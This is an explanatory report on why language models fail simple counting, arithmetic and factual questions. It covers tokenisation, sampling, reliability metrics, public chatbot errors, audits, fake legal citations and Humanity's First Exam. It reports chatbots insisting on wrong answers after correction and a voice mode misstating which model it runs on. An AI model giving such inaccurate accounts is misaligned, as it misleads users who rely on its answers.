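# Reliability of language models on simple factual and arithmetic questions, and what it implies for near-term risk

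## What a simple question tests and how a language model answers it

A language model is a computer system that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models. The strongest models now do research mathematics, but they sometimes miscount the letters in a word, get a multiplication wrong, or confidently state a wrong date.

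November 2026 offers an extreme case. On the 20th, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the 24th, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), an exam of questions that most people find easy. None of the 18 models they tested answered every question correctly every time. The best met the exam's standard of consistency on 92.4%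 of its groups of related questions. This score does not show how often models err in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked questions that at least one model got wrong in a trial.

Language models can do well on hard tasks and still fail easy ones, a pattern called uneven ability or, by many writers, jaggedness. It is not limited to one exam. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, gives the scientists' view that general-purpose models can excel in complex contexts and still fail at counting objects. This is puzzling mainly because people who can follow a proof in number theory can also count the letters in a word, so a model's failure at the easy task seems to prove that it could not do the hard one.

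People draw two conclusions from such errors. One is that today's AI systems pose little danger in the near term, since a machine that miscounts letters could hardly do anything very harmful. The other, the deferral argument, is that long-term safety work (research and policy on risks from AI systems much more capable than today's) can wait.

### What makes a question simple

A question counts as simple when most people would find it easy and it has one answer that anyone can check. Easy questions here include those that nearly everyone can answer with a reference book or a pencil, such as the year of a minor treaty or the product of two four-digit numbers, even if few people can answer them in their heads. Kelly and colleagues used a similar standard. Their reviewers kept a question only if people could solve it without expertise and if the task and the failure were easy to explain. They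 also required that a failure by a leading model look absurd beside its other abilities. This last requirement depends on what people expect of models at the time, so a failure that looks absurd in 2026 would have looked normal in 2022.

Simple questions test different abilities. Some require recall of a fact, such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The answer can't be worked out from the question, so the model must have learned it in training unless the software around the model looks it up. A calculation question contains everything needed to reach the answer by a known procedure. Memory alone is not enough for multiplying four-digit numbers, for example, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of them and ordinary text contains very few of their products. Other questions require operations on the text itself, such as counting the letters in a word, spelling it backwards or picking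 out the fifth word of a sentence. A person can find these answers by looking at the page, but a model can't read them off directly because of the form in which the network receives text.

An error in recall is therefore weak evidence about arithmetic, and an error in counting letters is weak evidence about either.

### From text to tokens

The best-known simple question is "How many r's are in strawberry?", which many models answered with "two". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models answer the plain version correctly, although in November 2025 leading chatbots still got slight variations wrong, such as a misspelt "strawberry" with an extra r. The question is still a good example of how a model produces an answer, because that process has not changed.

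Before a question reaches the network, a fixed procedure called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word or a group of digits, that the model reads and writes as one unit. Developers usually build the tokeniser by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Frequent words are mostly single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. Different models split text differently, and a capital letter can also change the tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

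Tokens are a compromise between letters and whole words. Writing letter by letter would take more computation, because every prediction requires another run of a very large network. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which takes 25 predictions letter by letter and six token by token. Using whole words would take even fewer predictions, but the vocabulary would have to be enormous and would still miss new words.

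A typical tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). Each piece is then replaced by a number, its position in the vocabulary list, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's. To count correctly, the model must have learned in training that the three pieces contain zero, one and two r's, and must then add them. Barolo, and Conde and colleagues, both attribute the well-known miscount to tokenisation, which is plausible, but only controlled experiments can confirm it.

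### From tokens to a sampled answer

The network turns each token's number into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and revises it layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. Finally, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, after the phrase "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Factual questions work the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" once "Charles" is in place.

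The software turns the probabilities into text by sampling. It picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose that after the words "The number of r's is", a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "3", the right answer, and 0.1 to "2" (invented but realistic figures). Someone who asks ten times will see about nine right answers and one wrong one, even though the model does not change between attempts. If the software picks "2", every later token depends on text that contains the mistake, and the model may go on to justify it fluently.

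Developers can adjust how random a model's answers are, usually with a setting called the temperature, τ. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the strawberry example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "3" from 90% to 98.8%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 75%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same question always gets the same answer. Lowering the temperature or using greedy decoding improves accuracy only if the most probable token is correct. If the model had given "2" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 40%, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the share of wrong answers from 60% to 69%, and greedy decoding would make the answer wrong every time.

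### What training, written steps and tools add

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. When it gives the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise that probability. Llama 3.1 405B, one model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. They give examples of what a model can learn this way, such as that "The square root of 4 is" leads to "2" and that "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" leads to "Virginia Woolf". The procedure treats both the arithmetic and the name as tokens to predict, and it does not check whether the text is true. The training text also ends at a certain date. Barolo notes that OpenAI released GPT-5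 in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024, so the model by itself had no information about the months between.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on hundreds of thousands of example questions and answers, then on people's ratings of its replies, and then on graded tasks such as mathematics problems, where a correct result earns a reward. heise online reports that much of the recent effort to improve models goes into this stage. Post-training can also fix one embarrassing error without fixing the weakness that caused it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents signs that developers have explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct "three" is weak evidence that a model can count the letters in other words.

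Some of this training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps help because each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. A model that first writes S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y can count the letters one at a time, instead of having to work from tokens such as "berry". But it can still make mistakes. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* describes a test in which an ordinary model, told to think step by step, spelled the word out correctly but still answered that it had two r's. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) includes a transcript in which a reasoning model correctly locates the r's at the third, eighth and ninth letters, then wavers, writing "I always thought strawberry has two Rs". These are single transcripts from 2025, so they show that written steps can fail to override a first guess, but not how often that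 happens in newer models.

Another remedy is to connect the model to tools such as a calculator, a web search or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the software around it carries the request out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Conde and colleagues observe that a traditional program counts letters much more efficiently than a language model. A web search can supply facts from after the training data ends. A model with a calculator does not have to do the multiplication itself, but it can still fail to use the calculator, enter the wrong figures or miscopy the result. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which tools the model had. Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions and answers so that the scores would reflect the model and not the tools around it.

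### Capability and reliability

The question "can it count letters?" is ambiguous because the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Capability is what a model can do on at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it answers correctly across repeated attempts and small changes to the question. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes much the same distinction, between tasks on which a model plainly fails and tasks on which its performance looks adequate but is unstable.

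Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it answers correctly on all k. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k are correct is p^k. If p is 0.9, the model fails all four of four attempts with probability 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand, so its pass@4 is 99.99%. Its pass^4 is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The gap between the two scores grows as k increases.

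| Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 4 (pass@4) | Right on all 4 (pass^4) | Right on all 100 (pass^100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 90.5% |

The formulas apply to each question separately, so a model's average accuracy on a test does not determine its pass@4 or pass^4. Suppose two models each score 90% on single attempts. The first has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is about 66%. The second always answers the same nine-tenths of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, so both of its scores are 90%. The first model can answer every question but is unreliable, while the second is perfectly consistent but lacks the capability to answer a tenth of them. The formulas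 also cannot predict the effect of rewording a question, which may change p itself, so researchers have to measure that effect directly.

This distinction partly explains what happened in November 2026. A search for a proof has to succeed only once, as long as a proof checker can tell the success from the failures. Rubinstein ran Alpöge's proof through several machine checks, which covered all 175,187 of its files and found no errors. Failed attempts would have used little besides computing time. Pass@k describes this situation, though blind repetition would not yield 17 million valid lines without a very capable model. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event gets one sampled answer and usually has no checker. A business that asks a model ten thousand simple questions a day will, at 99.9% accuracy, get about ten wrong answers daily.

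## Errors reported from chatbots in public use

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" became famous through screenshots. In late August 2024, users of several chatbots posted the wrong answer "two" on social media, and *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected some of the exchanges. In one, a user spelled the word out and counted three r's, and ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" but that there were still only two. The author John Scalzi reported that a user could persuade a chatbot that the answer was three, repeat the question in the same conversation and get the wrong answer again.

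Readers of the blog who tried the question got mixed results. One got correct counts for "raspberry" and "loganberry". Another asked Google's Gemini, which at the time showed alternative drafts of each answer. The main answer was "two", but one draft was correct. When the reader asked again, every draft was "two". Sampling would produce this pattern if the model gave "two" a high probability and the right answer a lower one. A screenshot of one answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give it.

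In the same discussion, a reader reported an error of recall. Asked who was the first woman to climb Aoraki/Mount Cook, New Zealand's highest mountain, ChatGPT answered Lucy Greenish, on 15 January 1910. Greenish was a real person, but she was an architect. Freda du Faur made the climb, in December 1910. About a year before giving this answer, ChatGPT had correctly linked du Faur to the climb when the same reader asked what she was best known for. The false answer had a plausible name and an exact date, so nothing in its form would have alerted someone who didn't already know the facts.

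By the end of May 2026, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears above its search results, had answered a query about the word "Google" with "There are 2 'p's in the word Google", according to PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*. TechRound, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, lists other errors by the same system. It counted one "r" in "poop", spelled "journalism" with a d, and correctly counted one p in the US president's surname before spelling it "t r p u m". Google told TechCrunch that counting within words was a known challenge and that it was working on a fix. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that the summary was still finding P's in "Google" on 3 June, and also describes trouble getting ChatGPT to count the N's in the days of the week. A new word is a better test than "strawberry" because developers may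 have trained their models on "strawberry". Other trick questions have spread in the same way, such as whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

In the best-known case of autumn 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen", which has four. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a new model for voice mode, on 8 July. The next day Gizmodo reported that a TikTok creator known as Husk had asked it how many e's the word contains and that it had answered "two". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes another clip, which Husk posted on 13 September. This time the voice mode answered "three", spelled the word out with all four e's, and answered "three" again. Husk objected several times, but the answer did not change. The repetitions add little evidence beyond the first error, because each reply continued a conversation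 that already contained the mistake.

### Which model gave the answer

In the September clip, ChatGPT's voice mode also named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode was still using the older GPT-Live-1. The employee said it could pass a question to a more powerful model when needed, but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection did not trigger the handover, and the employee called this a "good point".

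This arrangement is a form of routing, in which a product sends different requests to different models. Developers route requests because strong models are slower and cost more to run, and spoken conversation needs quick replies. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer with early access to GPT-Live, questions that need web search, deeper reasoning or complex work go to the company's leading model in the background (GPT-5.5 at launch), while GPT-Live keeps the conversation going. Counting the e's in a word does not seem to need any of these. If the product delegates according to how hard a question seems, GPT-Live will tend to answer the questions that people find easy, including those it gets wrong.

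The model a user gets also depends on what they pay. ChatGPT's voice users get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default, while paying users get the larger one, Quartz (2026) reported. Before July the gap was wider. In April, Willison pointed out that the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which identified it as a GPT-4o-era model, about two years old. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that this free voice mode would fumble "the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's most expensive coding model worked for an hour on a programming task.

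A product's accuracy can be far below that of the strongest model it uses. If a product sends a share r of letter-counting questions to a strong model with accuracy s, and the rest to a weak model with accuracy w, its overall accuracy is rs + (1 − r)w. With invented figures of 99.9% accuracy for the strong model, 70% for the weak one, and a tenth of the questions sent to the strong model, the product answers about 73% correctly. Making the strong model perfect would add only 0.01 percentage points, while sending it nine-tenths of the questions would raise the product's accuracy to about 97%.

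The "seventeen" clip is evidence about a product, but hardly any evidence about what OpenAI's best model can do, because that model did not answer. It is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the company's systems are too weak to be dangerous. Likewise, a record score by the best model is little evidence of how well a free voice assistant will answer. Routing does not explain every error of this kind, though, because the leading models that Kelly and colleagues tested directly also made mistakes on easy questions.

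### Audits of chatbot answers

A viral clip shows that a product can give a certain wrong answer, but not how often it does, because people post the failures and not the many successes. Some of the questions became popular because of the bad answers they received. According to Google's 2024 post *AI Overviews*, practically no one had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread. Even rare errors add up when a product has many users. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion people using AI Overviews each month. If each of them asked one question a month and one answer in a million were absurd, there would still be 2,500 absurd answers a month.

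An audit avoids this problem by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published one in October 2026, titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) gives the number of chatbots as five. For the first report, staff annotated by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, and consistency over time and between different wordings of a question. They also scored timeliness, meaning whether an answer was current and whether it indicated that its information might be out of date, and civic responsibility, which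 covered balance and the avoidance of misinformation on matters that affect democratic participation.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately, and that none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. The most consequential weakness was that they sometimes presented a superseded figure or policy as current, which matters when someone is asking about their entitlements. Several also left out necessary caveats. Rules on many subjects differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the chatbots gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer can be true for most people who ask and false for the rest, so a test that marks answers only as right or wrong may miss the error. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent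 answer altogether.

Asking the same questions daily makes the audit good at catching answers that change, which a test that asks once would miss, but it does not add questions to the sample. Five chatbots answering 22 questions on 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, all to the same 22 questions. Full Fact chose those questions for their public importance. Even if it had drawn them at random from everything people ask, the error rate for a chatbot that got a fifth of them wrong would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The audit is therefore better read as a list of the ways answers go wrong than as an estimate of how often they do.

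In an earlier trial, Full Fact tested models on false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models it asked wrongly described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some answers became correct days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Such corrections show that the web now has a good source on the question, but they don't show that the models have become better at judging pictures.

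The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study of news answers with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant flaw in 45% of the answers, according to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect citations, affected 31% of answers, while 20% contained major inaccuracies or outdated facts. Only the 20% figure is a rate of false content, so the broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* overstates the finding when it says that assistants misrepresent the news in 45% of cases. Gemini had significant problems in about three-quarters of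 its answers, mostly because of sourcing. If the four assistants contributed equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

An earlier round by the BBC alone had found significant problems in 51% of answers. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions in December 2024. The fall from 51% to 45% does not measure progress, because the second study added other countries, languages and broadcasters. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it seems not to have published another international round by early December 2026, so its figures describe products more than a year old. The nearest later test was more encouraging. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked about false stories spread by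 China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI products on voters' questions. In the October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report, adds that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of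 ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that a separate review of 3,000 AI-made voter guides found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. The reported error rates for this one election were 5.9%, 13.9% and up to 48%, depending on the task and on what the researchers counted as an error.

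Chatbot errors on financial questions can cost users money. In an audit of AI tools, the British consumer group Which? asked a question that deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000. The limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and their guidance could have led a saver to break the tax rules, TechRound reported. Which? also found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, though the law does not require British travellers to have it.

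### The accuracy of AI search summaries

The most precise public figures are for Google's AI Overviews. The AI start-up Oumi tested them at the request of The New York Times, whose article the Miami Herald also ran, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi ran 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be challenging. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Google's Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3. One wrong summary said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987 rather than 1986, and linked to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

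An AI model marked the answers, and it makes mistakes of its own. Oumi, which sells tools for building such checking models, says its staff measured the marking error rates by hand and allowed for them, although the sample was small. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on the original questions are within about three points of their scores on Google's own corrected set. The second objection still holds, and it undermines the article's most quoted claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure comes from multiplying five trillion searches a year by an error rate of about 9%, which assumes that every search brings up a summary and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

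The test also looked at whether the linked pages supported the summaries. Among correct answers, the share that the links did not fully support rose from 37% with the older model to 56% with Gemini 3. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported. Checking the links is the obvious way to catch the one answer in ten that is wrong, but a reader cannot tell whether a claim is true from a page that does not contain it. Repeating the search is not a reliable check either, since Google may generate a new summary each time, and two identical queries seconds apart can produce one right answer and one wrong one.

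### Invented citations in court

In November 2026 a false AI answer apparently reached the High Court in London. A senior crown prosecutor had cited a precedent that does not exist, and two judges called the explanation for it "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

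Courts are one of the few places where such errors leave a public record. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. One of the first cases was Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury claim. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, as much for standing by the fake cases as for citing them.

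The count rose from 116 in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States (Vaquill, 2026). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's latest figure, 2,334 on 23 November. Although the total keeps rising, the quarterly numbers for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Some of this fall may come from delay, because Charlotin relies partly on referrals and searches that turn up older decisions later.

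National counts use other definitions. The barrister Matthew Lee's British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, including suspected ones (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), that number covers undisclosed AI use and AI-written witness statements as well as invented law. In one of the 25 cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

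Courts penalize the people who relied on the chatbot. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Opponents and courts also lose time searching for cited cases that cannot be found. Some lawyers still win despite such errors because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

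None of these counts gives an error rate for the models, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants now prepare with AI, or how many invented citations pass unnoticed. Direct tests come closer to measuring one. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though these tools look up documents before they answer. An invented case reaches a judge only if the model produces it and the person filing it fails to check, so the database measures the two failures together. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and largely credits better models for the decline in 2026. But the same decline would occur if lawyers had learned to check their citations, even if models still invented just as many.

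## Tests that ask easy questions again and again

For Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind test from November 2026, researchers asked every model each question several times and marked all the answers. The test therefore gives error rates, which court records do not. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge.

### How Humanity's First Exam works

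Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts that showed new models failing elementary tasks. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the skills tested into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, identifying colours and doing basic arithmetic. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

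Each seed question had to be easy, test a single ability, and be one where a wrong answer would look absurd. In May and June 2026 the researchers put the candidate questions to five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5), four times each, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. This left 321 seeds, of which 136 went into the exam.

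Each of the 136 seed prompts has three variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one published example, the model sees a photograph of a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). In another, it has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

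The exam has 544 prompts, and 316 of them include an image. Google has published only 112 of the 544 and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The models could not search the web or run code.

### What the models scored

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, sampling six answers to every prompt. Their main measure, family pass^4, applies pass^k to whole families of prompts. A model passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts. A family can apparently earn partial credit, because the best score, 92.4%, does not correspond to a whole number of families out of 136. That would make sense because there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to a prompt, and some choices may be all correct while others are not. A more lenient measure, family pass@4, counts the families that a model solves at least once.

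The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and reached 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4, which means it made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen. On family pass^4, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, Faisal reports. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%, although it also solved more than 98% of the families at least once. All of these models can solve nearly everything in the exam, and they differ almost entirely in reliability.

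People make mistakes on these questions too. Google had four people try each seed, and at least three of the four answered correctly on every seed in the final exam, but the average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The leading models are therefore probably more accurate than the people who checked the exam. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only the seeds and does not show how often one person would get all 16 answers in a family right.

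Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). This is partly because 58% of the exam's prompts contain an image, but a prompt with an image also produced about twice as many errors as a prompt without one.

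Giving the models more time to reason before answering helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones, probably because written steps rely on what the model has already taken in. They can break a sum into easier parts, but if the model has misread the position of a mug, the later steps build on that error.

The exam tests little arithmetic. It contains three families of basic calculation, with 12 prompts in all, covering whole numbers, money and simple addition. Failing one family lowers a model's score in that category by 33 percentage points. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability, because a model that could pass only 37% of such families would still pass all three about one time in twenty. Another eight families test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule, which is closer to spelling and letter counting than most of the exam is.

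### The effect of choosing questions that models had failed

The researchers dropped the questions that all five panel models answered correctly every time, which raised the error rates that the exam reports. As an invented example, suppose they wrote 1,000 candidate questions, and that models have a 0.1% chance of error on 900 of them and a 10% chance on the other 100. The average error rate over all 1,000 is about 1.1%. Each of the five models tries each question four times, and a question stays only if at least one of those 20 attempts is wrong. About 18 of the first 900 questions and 88 of the other 100 would stay. The average error rate on the remaining questions is about 8.3%, nearly eight times the original figure.

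The real distortion may be larger or smaller. The leading models at the exam's release were newer than those on the panel and may not share their weaknesses, which would bring their scores closer to normal. But the filter removes the questions that models answer most dependably, so it lowers family pass^4 much more than family pass@4. The filter may also have affected the ranking, because the panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same developer tend to fail on the same questions, the exam is slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's later models than for OpenAI's.

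The errors are nonetheless real, and a test built from likely failures is an efficient way to find out whether leading models still fail at things most people can do.

### Errors cluster on particular questions

The gap between Astra's 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole families is much smaller than it would be if its errors were independent. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get 16 in a row right with probability 0.978^16, or about 70%. The same calculation gives 72% for a model that is right 98% of the time and 52% for one that is right 96% of the time. The top five models averaged 85.8% on whole families.

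The difference means that errors come in clusters, with Astra close to perfect on most families and quite unreliable on a few. Its error rate of 2.2% works out to an average of 0.35 wrong answers per set of 16. Only 7.6% of the sets contain any error, so those sets must average about 0.35 ÷ 0.076, or 4.6, wrong answers each. If the errors were independent, 30% of the sets would contain at least one, and those sets would average 1.2 wrong answers each.

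An average of 4.6 wrong answers in 16 could arise in two ways. The model might get one of the four prompts wrong nearly every time and the other three right, or it might get each of the four wrong about 29% of the time. The real results are probably a mixture. The difference matters because a common remedy for unreliable answers is to ask several times and take the majority answer. With five attempts, this raises accuracy from 71% to about 85% on a prompt that the model gets wrong 29% of the time. On a prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong, the majority answer is wrong too, and the agreement makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

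Such stubborn errors do occur. Elorian, an AI company, announced another visual test in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One example shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian picked its examples to display failures, so they don't measure how common such errors are, but they do show that neither repeating a question nor consulting a rival company's model is a dependable check.

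Clustering also affects what a single-attempt score implies for long tasks. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps, because small errors compound. If errors were independent, the chance of finishing without an error would fall below half after 35 steps at 98% accuracy, or 17 steps at 96%. With clustered errors, the outcome depends on which steps the task contains. A model could complete hundreds of steps of a kind it handles well, then fail repeatedly at one it handles poorly.

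### The zero-error horizon

Humanity's First Exam can only find weaknesses that someone thought to write a question about. When a computer can generate and mark the problems, researchers can test every case instead. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) uses this idea to propose a measure called the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which the model makes no errors.

A model's horizon is the largest n for which it answers every problem of size n or smaller correctly. To find it, the tester fixes the model, the type of problem and the exact wording of the prompt, then runs every problem of size 1, every problem of size 2, and so on, until the model gets one wrong. Sato judges the answer the model gives under greedy decoding, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

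For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of the two factors. A horizon of 126 therefore means that the model multiplied all 15,876 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 126 correctly, and then got at least one of the 253 new pairs involving 127 wrong. Sato obtained exactly this result for GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI released in December 2025, and also tested it on three other tasks:

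| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | First failure | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even or odd? | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Are the parentheses balanced? | Length of the string | 10 | A string of 11 parentheses | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours so that linked points differ | Number of points | 4 | Five points joined by four links | 2 | 3 |

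The failure on parentheses is odd because a person could answer "no" from the length alone. Balanced parentheses come in pairs, so a string of 11 can never be balanced. In January 2026, Sato also tried parentheses on ChatGPT's web version with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, and it still often called unbalanced strings balanced.

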